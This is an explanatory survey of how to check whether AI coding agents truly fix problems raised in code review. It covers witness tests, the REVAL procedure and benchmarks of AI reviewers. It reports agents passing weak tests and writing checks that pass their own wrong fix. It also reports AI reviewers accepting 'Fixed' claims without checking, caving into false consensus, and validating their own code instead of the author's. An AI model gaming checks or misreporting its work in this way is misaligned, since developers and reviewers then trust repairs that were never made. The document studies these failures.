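| Version of the code | `'-3'` | `'0'` | `'7'` | Verdict |
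|---|---|---|---|---|
| r0 and r1 | fail | fail | pass | present |
| r2 | pass | fail | pass | present |
| r3 | pass | pass | pass | fixed |
| r4 | pass | fail | pass | present |
| A function that always raises an error | pass | pass | fail | present |

It is worth running a new set on the commented revision first. If every check passes there, the set doesn't capture the defect.

### Checks that are too weak or too strict

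A check can reproduce the reported defect and still be nearly useless. Suppose the check for `'-3'` only required the result to differ from -3. It would fail on the original code, but an agent could pass it by returning 3.

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) measured how much such weak tests help an agent that is fixing a bug. The researchers gave the agent bug reports and tests that other tools had written from the same reports. They took the tests that failed on the faulty code and passed on the correct fix, ran them on deliberately flawed fixes, and used the results to divide the tests into a stricter and a laxer half. The stricter tests raised the share of bugs the agent fixed from 67.3% to 75.8%. The laxer tests left the share unchanged at 69.5%. Tests that failed even on the correct fix lowered it from 44.5% to 40.9%.

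Tests can also be too strict, which in a review would mean sending back a good repair. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 reported issues, then ran them on 82,579 patches already classified as correct or incorrect using the projects' own tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests caught an average of 88.57% of the incorrect patches per task, but only 50.20% of the correct patches passed. For an issue in the web server Caddy, a correct patch failed because the model's test required an error when a certain setting was empty, which the issue did not mention.

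The tests classified every patch correctly in only 9.21% of tasks, the best result of any agent. This is a strict standard, because tasks averaged about 130 patches each and Lu and colleagues had removed the easy tasks. Their "correct" labels are also only as reliable as the official tests.

Official tests have gaps too. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes strengthening a coding benchmark's tests by writing plausible but wrong fixes and adding tests that catch them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests failed the strengthened ones. But the researchers first had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks, because those tests depended on details of one particular fix.

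A reviewer can test a witness set against wrong fixes in the same way. For example, changing `<= 0` to `< 0` in the repaired `parse_quantity` should make at least one check fail. If none does, the set needs another case.

The checks should also be written by somebody other than the agent making the repair, preferably before the repair exists, because an agent that has misread a comment will probably write checks with the same mistake. In *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, an agent that wrote both the fix and the test got both wrong in 19.9% of tasks, compared with the 10.6% expected if the errors were independent. Hard tasks make both errors more likely, which may explain part of the excess. But in 80 of the 166 tasks the agent failed, its test passed on its own wrong fix as well as on the correct one, so it stopped too early.

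### Tests made from human review comments

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turned human reviewers' comments into tests on a larger scale. One comment concerned a function in python-telegram-bot that should reject malformed keyboard layouts but would crash on the input `[1]`. The test calls the function with `[1]` and checks that it returns `False`.

GPT-5.2 wrote the tests from each comment and the code before and after the developers' repair. It had up to three attempts to produce a test that failed on the old code and passed on the new. Many comments dropped out along the way:

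| Stage | Comments left |
|---|---|
| Collected from pull requests | 1,313 |
| Describes a specific problem that a test could verify | 595 |
| Has a test that fails before the repair and passes after it | 481 |
| A coding agent passed the test after reading only the comment and the code | 234 |

More than half of the comments excluded at the first filter may have needed no repair, since the filter removed questions, thanks and praise along with vague criticism, but the researchers give no breakdown. The last step is more relevant to judging an agent's responses. Claude Code received the reviewer's comment but not the test, and for 247 of the 481 comments it never produced a revision that passed. Some of those revisions may have been partial fixes, and others may have failed because the test required the developers' own solution. The figures don't separate the two.

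Only 42 of the final 234 tests run the code in question. The other 192 inspect its text, such as for a certain name or pattern. In the PostHog project, a reviewer asked for a `TextField`, a database field without a length limit, and the test checks that `TextField` appears in the source. Such a test is useful when the reviewer asked for a particular construction, but it may fail on an equally good alternative, and it doesn't show that the program works.

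Two of the researchers assessed 50 of the tests against the original comments and agreed on 84%. The disagreements involved tests that covered only part of a comment or fitted one implementation too closely.

Zhang and colleagues built the tests to evaluate AI reviewers. Each of four review tools commented on the original code, and a coding agent revised the code in response. The revisions passed between 20.1% and 32.1% of the tests, depending on the tool, and 41.5% of the tests passed with at least one tool. These rates mostly reflect whether the tools noticed the same problems as the human reviewers, so they don't show how often an agent fixes a problem that a reviewer has pointed out.

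GPT-5.2 could also read the finished repair, which is not available during a real review. Witnesses for a new comment have to come from the comment and the faulty code alone.

### How REVAL keeps a verdict up to date

Once the witnesses exist, the simplest policy is to run all of them at every revision. Alenezi's procedure REVAL is meant to reach the same verdicts with fewer runs. For each concern, it records the latest verdict, the revision it applies to, the witnesses with their results, and a dependency footprint.

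The footprint lists the parts of the program that the results depended on, with a copy of their text. A tracer, which logs the functions a program calls, finds them while the witnesses run. The footprint includes those functions, the constants and other file-level variables they read, and a list of the names defined in each file involved. The names are needed because a new definition can change the behaviour of old code. If somebody adds a function called `int` to the file with `parse_quantity`, then `parse_quantity` will call it instead of Python's built-in `int`, even though the text of `parse_quantity` hasn't changed.

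REVAL then works as follows:

1. Run the witnesses on the commented revision and save the record.
2. When a new revision arrives, compare every item in the footprint with its saved text.
3. If nothing in the footprint has changed, keep the verdict and the number of the revision that supports it.
4. If something has changed, run all the witnesses again and replace the whole record, including the footprint.
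5. If a witness can't find the code it is meant to test, record the verdict as undetermined and try again at every new revision until it can.

This is what happens to the comment on `parse_quantity`, with an unrelated edit added before r4:

| Revision | Change within the footprint | Action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| r0 | first assessment | run | present |
| r1 | new layout of `parse_quantity` | run again | present |
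| r2 | guard in `parse_quantity` | run again | present |
| r3 | `parse_quantity` now calls a helper | run again | fixed |
| Edit to the delivery prices | none | keep | fixed, as tested at r3 |
| r4 | weaker condition in the helper | run again | present |

The helper is part of the footprint from r3, when `parse_quantity` first calls it, so REVAL runs the witnesses again at r4 even though the function the reviewer commented on has not changed.

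If an agent renames or deletes `parse_quantity`, REVAL abstains with the verdict "undetermined". This means that either the checks need a new target or the function is gone, but REVAL can't distinguish between the two. It still tries the checks at every revision because someone may add the function back without changing any existing code.

### When an old verdict is safe to keep

Alenezi proves that keeping a verdict is equivalent to rerunning the same witnesses, under two assumptions. The witnesses must be deterministic, meaning the same code always gives the same results. The footprint must be complete, meaning any two revisions with the same text for every item in it give the same results.

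Suppose REVAL last ran the witnesses at revision *a*, and at a later revision *r* every item in the footprint has the same text. Because the footprint is complete, the witnesses would give the same results at *r* as at *a*. The verdict depends only on those results, so it would also be the same.

Completeness is hard to achieve in a real program. The shop might read its minimum quantity from a settings file or fetch it over the network, and the tracer would record neither. Results can also depend on the date or on random numbers. For such cases, Alenezi prescribes a more cautious rule, such as running the witnesses at every revision. The programs in the study had no such dependencies, so the rule never applied.

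The proof also doesn't show that the witnesses match the comment. If `'-3'` were the only witness, REVAL would report the defect fixed at r2, just as rerunning that check would.

### The false-resolution rate

To compare methods, Alenezi uses the false-resolution rate. It counts a concern at one revision as one state, leaves out the original revision r0, and considers only states in which the concern is truly present:

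```
                           present states that the method calls fixed
false-resolution rate  =  --------------------------------------------
                                      all present states
```

The concern about `parse_quantity` is present at r1, r2 and r4, so the denominator is 3:

| Method | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True status | present | present | fixed | present | |
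| "Outdated" label | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| `'-3'` at every revision | present | fixed | fixed | fixed | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Three witnesses until they first pass | present | present | fixed | fixed | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Three witnesses at every revision | present | present | fixed | present | 0/3 = 0.00 |

A method that never calls anything fixed would also score zero, so the rate is not enough on its own. Alenezi also reports how reliable the "fixed" verdicts are and what share of recurrences a method detects.

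### Results on 441 constructed histories

The study's 441 concerns are variations on only 12 review comments. Each comment belongs to a two-file Python program with a defect such as a leaked file handle or unsafe use of text in a database query. Alenezi wrote partial fixes, complete fixes and later regressions for each program and combined them in up to 13 sequences. Each sequence occurs three times, with unrelated edits in random places.

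The histories contain 1,284 assessments made after the original comments. Six or seven hidden checks per program showed that the defect was present in 631 cases and fixed in 561, and could not establish its status in the other 92.

The study compared REVAL with two methods that run no code. One marks a concern as fixed once the cited lines change, and never changes that result. The other marks a concern as fixed if the function has more defensive code, such as conditions and error handling, than it had at r0. Other methods used witnesses but stopped checking once the witnesses had passed. The three-witness versions used the reviewer's example and two checks drawn at random from the hidden list.

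| Method | False-resolution rate | Recurrences detected | Test runs per concern after r0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lines | 0.73 | 5% | 0 |
| Defensive-looking code | 0.37 | 36% | 0 |
| Reviewer's example, until it first passes | 0.48 | 0% | 1.11 |
| Reviewer's example, with REVAL | 0.37 | 45% | 1.91 |
| Three witnesses, until they first pass | 0.30 | 0% | 3.51 |
| Three witnesses, at every revision | 0.11 | 80% | 8.73 |
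| Three witnesses, with REVAL | 0.11 | 80% | 5.73 |

Using three witnesses instead of one reduced the rate under REVAL from 0.37 to 0.11. With the same three witnesses, continuing to check after the first success reduced it from 0.30 to 0.11. The 95% confidence interval for REVAL's 0.11 runs from 0.06 to 0.16, but it is only a rough guide because it is based on 12 comments.

The search for defensive code did as well overall as REVAL with the reviewer's example, but made different mistakes. It never accepted a cosmetic edit as a fix, since new formatting adds no conditions. However, it accepted 93% of partial fixes, which do add conditions, and 92% of the states where someone had weakened a helper elsewhere.

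REVAL with three witnesses accepted no cosmetic edits, but it accepted 25% of partial fixes and 30% of the weakened helpers because the remaining defect affected only inputs that the witnesses did not cover. The false acceptance rate fell to 5.8% with four witnesses and 2.6% with five. However, the extra witnesses came from the same list of six or seven checks that determined the true status, so five witnesses covered most of that list. Another set of five checks may not work as well.

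In all 6,420 comparisons, which cover five random choices of witnesses, REVAL gave the same verdict as running every witness at every revision. The proof predicts this agreement for a complete footprint. A version that tracked only functions missed every defect that returned through a changed constant.

The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of histories. REVAL's rate would have been 0.25 if every present concern in the study had been a partial fix, and zero if every one had been a cosmetic edit.

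### Witnesses written from the comment alone

REVAL's witnesses had come from the hidden list, so they were well-chosen checks that nobody would have during a review. Alenezi therefore ran a second experiment in which an AI agent wrote three witnesses for each of the 12 comments. The agent received only the comment and the file it referred to, not the later revisions or the hidden checks. A separate agent used the same material to write the longer list that now determined the true status.

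With these witnesses, REVAL had a false-resolution rate of 0.13 and detected 88% of recurrences. The false-resolution rate was 0.32 when stopping at the first success and 0.36 when using only one witness. The witnesses written from the comments performed about as well as those from the hidden list, although the interval for the 0.13 rate is wide (0.00 to 0.26).

The remaining errors came from three comments. The first was about a function that crashed when averaging an empty list. The agent did not test an empty tuple, another kind of Python sequence, on which some of the partial fixes still failed. The second was about a missing user profile, and the agent did not test a profile that existed but was empty. The third was the comment on e-mail addresses, which the two agents had understood differently.

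REVAL never rejected a concern that the independent list counted as fixed. That looks much better than the tests in Lu and colleagues' study, which on average failed about half of the correct patches. But each of the 12 programs had only a few correct versions, all written by the same person, so REVAL had little chance to reject an unusual but valid repair. The two agents also came from the same model family and may share reading habits that a human reviewer doesn't have. Alenezi told them not to open other files but did not block access.

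Alenezi proposes that an assistant draft the witnesses and the reviewer confirm or correct them. The reviewer could then decide whether an empty tuple counts before the agent starts its repair. The experiment did not include that step, so we don't know how much of reviewers' time it would take.

### Fewer test runs but a longer running time

REVAL needed 34% fewer test runs than checking everything at every revision, but it took 3.3 times as long, averaging 1.64 milliseconds per concern compared with 0.50. Each check in the study took about 0.044 milliseconds, so skipping one saved little time, and the tracer made every run 2.8 times slower. Splitting each revision's code into functions and variables so that REVAL could compare their text took another 0.73 milliseconds per concern, while the comparison took 0.01 milliseconds.

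REVAL saved three test runs per concern and added 1.27 milliseconds of other work, so it saves time overall only if a single run takes more than about 0.42 milliseconds. A test that starts a database or opens a web page takes far longer, so REVAL would probably save time in many real projects, but Alenezi did not measure any real projects. For quick checks like those on `parse_quantity`, running all of them at every revision is faster and simpler.

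### What the experiment leaves open

Because the histories are artificial, the 0.73 for changed lines doesn't estimate how often GitHub's "outdated" label misleads reviewers. Alenezi wrote every partial fix to pass the reviewer's example, which helps explain why a single witness did so badly. In a real pull request, the example will sometimes fail on a partial fix and expose it.

The competing methods were also simple. The search for defensive code follows a fixed rule, and the study did not test a language model or a person reading the revisions. It therefore can't show that witnesses work better than a careful reader.

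Comments on design or clarity are common, and they usually can't have a witness. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) used a language model to sort 19,007 review comments on agents' pull requests. It assigned 38.5% to functions, logic and new features, where a witness is often possible. Restructuring, documentation and style together made up about 36%, though a program can check some style rules.

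The record could still be useful for such comments. A person could judge that an explanation is now clear, and the system could save the text that the judgement was based on. It would then request a new judgement only if that text changed. Alenezi suggests using a language model as the judge in this way but has not tested it.

### The proposed study of real pull requests

Alenezi has published a plan to test the approach on real review histories, starting from the AIDev dataset. It would follow about 300 concerns from at least 15 repositories, initially in Python and limited to defects that a program can check. Two people would independently judge whether each comment was valid and whether the concern was present at each revision. Someone would also write independent tests for 30 to 50 of the concerns.

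The researchers would compare these judgements with the actual state of the threads and the "outdated" labels. They would also compare language models that judge each revision separately, models that can read the full history, and models that work with a record like REVAL's. All the models would receive the same information and budgets.

Finding enough suitable cases may be difficult. Fewer than one in twelve of the merged AIDev pull requests that Peralta and colleagues read contained a cycle in which a reviewer gave feedback and the agent alone revised the code.

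The plan states in advance which results would count against the approach. If resolved threads and outdated comments usually coincided with real repairs, reviewers would have less reason to distrust them. If the evidence records did not reduce false resolutions compared with a model given the same information and budget, they would not justify the added complexity.

Rechecking would also be much less useful if defects rarely returned after a correct repair. In a study by Oliveira and colleagues, developers reversed fewer than 1% of the readability changes that had reached the main codebase. If agents undo defect repairs as rarely, a team could stop running a good witness once it had passed.

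## How well AI reviewers track defects across rounds

Many review comments describe defects that can't be demonstrated by running code, so someone has to read each new revision and decide whether the defect is still there. Increasingly, another language model does this. To do it well, the model has to connect an old comment with the author's reply and a later edit that may be in a different file.

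### Review histories with known answers

*From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MCR-Bench, a benchmark for this task built from 2,269 pull requests to GitHub projects in five programming languages. In each one, people commented on the code and the author responded with new commits. The reviews lasted two to ten rounds, averaging 3.8, and the projects eventually merged all the pull requests. The researchers excluded any that were later found to have introduced a bug.

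For every round, a set of "defect cards" lists the problems that reviewers raised. Each card gives a description, a location, a type, a severity and one of four states. The shop's discount function would go through all four:

| Round | What happens | State |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer objects that the function accepts any percentage | new |
| 2 | The author blocks discounts above 100 but not negative ones | open |
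| 3 | The author blocks both | resolved |
| 4 | A rewrite for member discounts loses the check | reopened |

A "reopened" defect is a recurrence in Alenezi's sense. "Defect" is used broadly here, because about two-thirds of the cards concern documentation, layout, code structure or missing tests.

A language model drafted the cards. It looked for reviewers' objections in each round separately, then merged those about the same problem and used the full history to assign the states. Zheng and colleagues ran this process three times and kept a pull request only if the results agreed. Two experienced developers then checked each remaining case independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. The first two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

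The filter probably removed many ambiguous cases, which would make the benchmark easier than ordinary reviews. Annotators assigned the labels by reading the code and the discussion, so a partial fix that fooled both them and the reviewer would count as resolved. People wrote the code in MCR-Bench, so it measures how well models follow a review, not how often coding agents respond superficially.

### Finding a defect and knowing its state

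Seven models received each pull request's description, current diff and discussion so far. Another model judged whether the defects they reported matched the cards. The F1 score combines the share of reports that were correct with the share of defects found, and a perfect reviewer would score 1.

| Model | Reports that were correct | Defects found | F1 | Correct state, if found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
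| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.9% | 63.0% | 0.551 | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.2% | 56.1% | 0.542 | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.1% | 54.1% | 0.532 | not given |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 62.5% | 45.5% | 0.490 | 72.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 59.6% | 44.2% | 0.470 | 64.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.0% | 34.9% | 0.373 | 46.0% |
| Qwen3 Max | 45.9% | 34.1% | 0.357 | 44.3% |

The last column counts only the defects each model found, so it overstates how well the models track defects. Multiplying it by the share of defects found gives a rough estimate of how often each model both found a defect and gave its correct state. That was about half the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 40% for GPT-5.2, and about 15% for Qwen3 Max.

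All seven models are older or smaller than today's leading ones, which would probably do better, so the results are more useful for showing which parts of the task are hard. Missing checks, such as the one in the discount function, were the easiest to find, at 56% on average. Objections to how code was split up or arranged were the hardest, at 39%.

Zheng and colleagues adapted two dedicated review tools, PR-Agent and Hybrid-Review, to reviews with several rounds. In most cases, a model did worse inside either tool than when it received the task directly. Claude Haiku 4.5's F1 score fell from 0.551 to 0.257 in PR-Agent. Both tools were designed to comment on a pull request once, so they may discard the history that a later round depends on.

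### What happens in later rounds

Scores tended to fall as reviews went on, but not for every model. These are the F1 scores for five of them:

| Model | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 7 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
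| GLM-4.7 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.33 |

Between rounds 2 and 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 12 points and GPT-5.2 lost 3, while GLM-4.7 gained 3. Scores in the last rounds are too erratic to interpret. About 85% of the pull requests had three to five rounds, so few cases remain after round 5. In round 10, four of the seven models scored exactly 0.3333, which suggests an average over a handful of cases.

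Even the earlier decline may not be due only to the length of the history, since pull requests that need many rounds are likely to contain harder changes. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to give a model the same revision with and without the earlier rounds.

### How an unrepaired defect gets past the reviewer

Four programmers sorted the models' errors by cause. Almost half of the missed defects came from the three causes that let a superficial response pass review.

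The most common type of miss was forgetting an open defect, at 25.1% of misses. Suppose the partial fix to the discount function arrives with a new voucher page. The reviewing model comments on the voucher page but doesn't mention the discount defect again, even though nobody has claimed it is fixed.

In another 15.2% of misses, the model treated a partial fix as complete. For example, it might mark the comment as resolved because of the new guard against discounts above 100, even though the code still accepts negative discounts.

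In 6.5% of misses, the AI reviewer accepted the developer's claim, such as "Fixed, percentages are now limited", without checking the code. Coding agents may make a similar error by accepting mistaken criticism.

Most of the other misses had little to do with the earlier rounds. In 23.4%, the model overlooked a connection between distant parts of the code, and in 22.3% it failed to understand what the code was supposed to do.

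These percentages are shares of the missed defects, so they don't give the chance that a particular bad fix will pass review. The causes are also partly guesswork. If a model leaves a defect off its list after a partial fix, it may have failed to carry the defect forward or accepted the fix without comment, and the output can look the same in both cases.

### Repaired defects reported as new

Models made the opposite error more often. In the largest group of false alarms (32.5%), the model relied on old comments or code and reported a defect that the author had already fixed. Most of the others were optional suggestions presented as defects (27.8%) or objections that ignored the project's conventions (22.4%).

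The same tendency appears when a model found a defect but gave it the wrong state:

| Correct state | Model's answer | Share of wrong states |
|---|---|---|
| resolved | new | 38.3% |
| open | new | 22.1% |
| resolved | open | 18.2% |
| open | resolved | 16.0% |

More than half of these errors would send repaired code back to its author, and about one in six would let a defect through. Calling an open defect "new" may start a duplicate discussion, but it does less harm because the defect still gets attention.

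A false alarm does more harm when a coding agent acts on it. A human author can point to the repair. Bui found that agents often edit correct code after a mistaken complaint, so a reviewer that raises a repaired defect again gives the agent another chance to break the repair.

MCR-Bench provides little evidence about recurrences. Errors involving reopened defects were rare, but so were reopened defects.

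### Why a second look added false alarms

A reviewer may also raise more false alarms just because someone asks it to look again. *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, March 2026) reports an experiment on 30 texts written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of Python code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. The same model reviewed every text in a new session, without seeing the conversation that had produced it.

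In some versions of the experiment, the reviewer then wrote follow-up questions, and another session answered them as the author. A further session reviewed the text again. The table gives averages per text, combining the findings from both reviews.

| Review | Planted errors found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 0.376 |
| Second review, with the questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 0.303 |
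| Second review, with the questions only | 2.96 | 9.17 | 0.293 |
| Second review, with nothing from the first | 3.10 | 9.70 | 0.263 |

With the questions and answers, the second review produced about nine false alarms for every additional error it found. It found no additional planted errors in half of the texts. According to Song, the first review catches the easy errors, and the model then invents problems because the prompt asks for new ones.

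Some reviewers also criticised the author's answers rather than the text, which accounted for three of the four new findings in one pilot case. Song told later reviewers to ignore the quality of the answers, but the average number of false alarms in the pilot fell only from 11.4 to 10.5. Something similar could happen in a pull request if a reviewing model disputes an agent's explanation instead of examining its code.

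The scoring exaggerates the problem somewhat because it penalised a second review for finding the same errors again. Without the repeats, the share of correct findings would still fall from roughly 34% after one review to 24% after two unconnected ones. The scoring also counted real mistakes that nobody had planted as false alarms, but Song checked 20 borderline cases by hand and found no such mistakes.

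A more serious limit for code review is that the text did not change between the two reviews. In a pull request, each round brings a revision that may contain a bad fix or a new defect. The experiment therefore supports narrowing later rounds rather than skipping them, by asking a question such as whether the defects already raised are gone and searching for new defects only in the changed code.

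*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found, in contrast, that a second look helped. Four models reviewed 174 Python pull requests, each known to have introduced a defect. The models detected more of these defects when they were given their own earlier comments and told to find what they had missed. The gains ranged from 2.9 to 12.6 percentage points, depending on the model and on which of three other models did the scoring. The share of useful comments also rose. Even then, the best systems found only about a third of the known defects.

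The two studies define a bad comment differently. Pereira and colleagues counted any valid suggestion as useful, whereas Song counted any comment that didn't identify a planted error as a false alarm. A second review that produces many minor but reasonable remarks would therefore score well by Pereira's measure and badly by Song's. The reviewers in *CR-Bench-v2* that made a second pass also had more detailed instructions from the start, so the extra pass may not explain the whole gain.

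### A reviewer that runs its own fix

Some reviewers can run code to check a claim or a plausible-looking edit, but this helps only if they run the right code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) reports a November 2026 audit in which OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed 300 short Python programs, of which 143 were labelled correct and 157 had a bug. The agent had to decide whether each program met its written requirement, explain any fault and propose a fix.

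The agent ran commands in 171 of the 300 reviews. In 168 of them, it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. In one, it ran the program under review, and in the other two, its attempts to run anything failed. All 171 reviews ended in a rejection, so whenever the agent accepted a program, it had only read it.

A reviewer whose own version passes a test has shown that it can write working code, but not that the submitted program fails. A reviewer of the discount function could write a correct range check and see it reject -20 without ever calling the author's function with -20. To confirm the objection, the reviewer has to run the author's version first.

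The agent accepted none of the buggy programs in this test, so its habit caused no missed defects. But it rejected 26 of the correct programs, or 18.2%. Six models that could not run code rejected an average of 8.8% of the same programs, although one of them, GPT-6 Luna, rejected 16.8%. The agent's higher rate may therefore be due more to the model than to tool use.

Some of the 26 rejections may also have been right. Farrag later examined programs that the six models had rejected and found real faults in many that had passed the benchmark's tests. Correcting the labels reduced the six models' false rejection rate across the whole study from 16.0% to 5.9%.

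The agent may have run its own version because it was asked for a fix. The programs were also single functions with no earlier comments or revisions. A reviewer checking a repair in a repository may behave differently, but its log should record whether it ran the author's code.

### Fresh sessions and lists of earlier findings

Several studies have compared how well AI reviewers find errors when organised in different ways. None of them measured whether some arrangements are better at telling repaired defects from unrepaired ones.

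Starting the reviewer in a new session, without the conversation in which a model wrote the code, is meant to stop it from defending its own decisions. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this on the same 30 texts. A review in a new session had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the session that had produced the text. (Song matched findings to errors differently here, so these scores are not comparable with those in the table above.)

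A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not statistically significantly different from the new session's score. Song first reported a clear advantage for the new session, but withdrew the claim after finding that it depended on one of three runs and on records that could not be verified. The evidence therefore favours a new session over asking the same session again, though some of the reviews were also in different languages. It doesn't show that a new session is better than a single self-review.

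A completely fresh reviewer has no record of earlier reviewers' objections, so it might miss that a rejected approach has returned, or raise a point that somebody has already settled. One remedy is to give it a short list of earlier findings and their current status, without the discussion. Song recommends something like this but did not test it.

In the closest test, by Pereira and colleagues, models received their earlier comments as a list with a file, line, description and severity for each. The code had not changed, so the list had no outdated entries. In a real review, a list that still describes a repaired defect as open could cause the kind of false alarms that were common in MCR-Bench. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) proposes, as future work, a memory for reviewers that draws on past discussions and removes stale information. The record that Alenezi keeps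 for each concern could serve as such a list, but it is also untested with a language model.

### Parallel reviews and a critic

Several models can also review the same revision independently. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song combined three reviews and kept only the findings that appeared in at least two. This took three times the work and raised the F1 score only slightly, from 0.376 for a single review to 0.393.

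Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reports a later experiment that kept every finding from either of two reviews. One review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the 150 planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

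Voting removes many false alarms, but it also discards an objection about an unrepaired defect if only one reviewer noticed it. Whether to vote or keep every objection depends on which error matters more. If the aim is to catch superficial responses, one well-supported objection should be enough to keep a comment open.

In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) paired a reviewer with a critic that could challenge its findings before anyone edited the code, and compared this setup with independent reviewers on 100 real pull requests. Another model scored each review by how well it matched human reviewers' comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all the roles.

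| Arrangement | F1 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.503 |
| Three independent reviewers and a model that combines their reviews | 0.501 |
| Reviewer and critic | 0.457 |
| Reviewer and critic who must cite evidence | 0.533 |

Adding independent reviewers made almost no difference, and the first version of the critic did worse than one reviewer alone. In one case, the reviewer approved the code, but the critic raised a real defect. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the final review left out the defect. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. In another case, the critic agreed with several speculative concerns and added one of its own.

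Qiu and Gill then changed the rules so that the critic had to agree, cite code that contradicted a finding, or raise a concern it could not yet prove. If it raised a concern, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed or refuted the defect. This version scored highest, but its lead over two independent reviewers is small, and Qiu and Gill revised the rules after studying failures on the same 100 pull requests. The gain might be smaller or disappear on new pull requests.

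The reviewer and critic also helped an agent fix reported bugs. With them, the agent solved 75.2% of 500 tasks from real Python projects, compared with 71.6% without them, but it used about 4.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for). In one task, from the plotting library matplotlib, the reviewer at first accepted a patch that treated only the symptom. The critic objected, and the agent then fixed the cause.

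On a task from the astronomy library Astropy, the extra review did harm. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately, a case the bug report had not mentioned. The critic did not object that this was out of scope. The agent added code for that case and removed a setting that had been stable, and the patch failed its tests. A simple patch written without any review had passed.

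The evidence rule could also apply to a coding agent's replies. If the agent answered a comment on the discount function with "Fixed", the reviewing model would have to cite the lines that reject negative percentages and those above 100 before it closed the thread. Qiu and Gill tested the rule only between two reviewing models, so its effect on a coding agent's replies is unknown.
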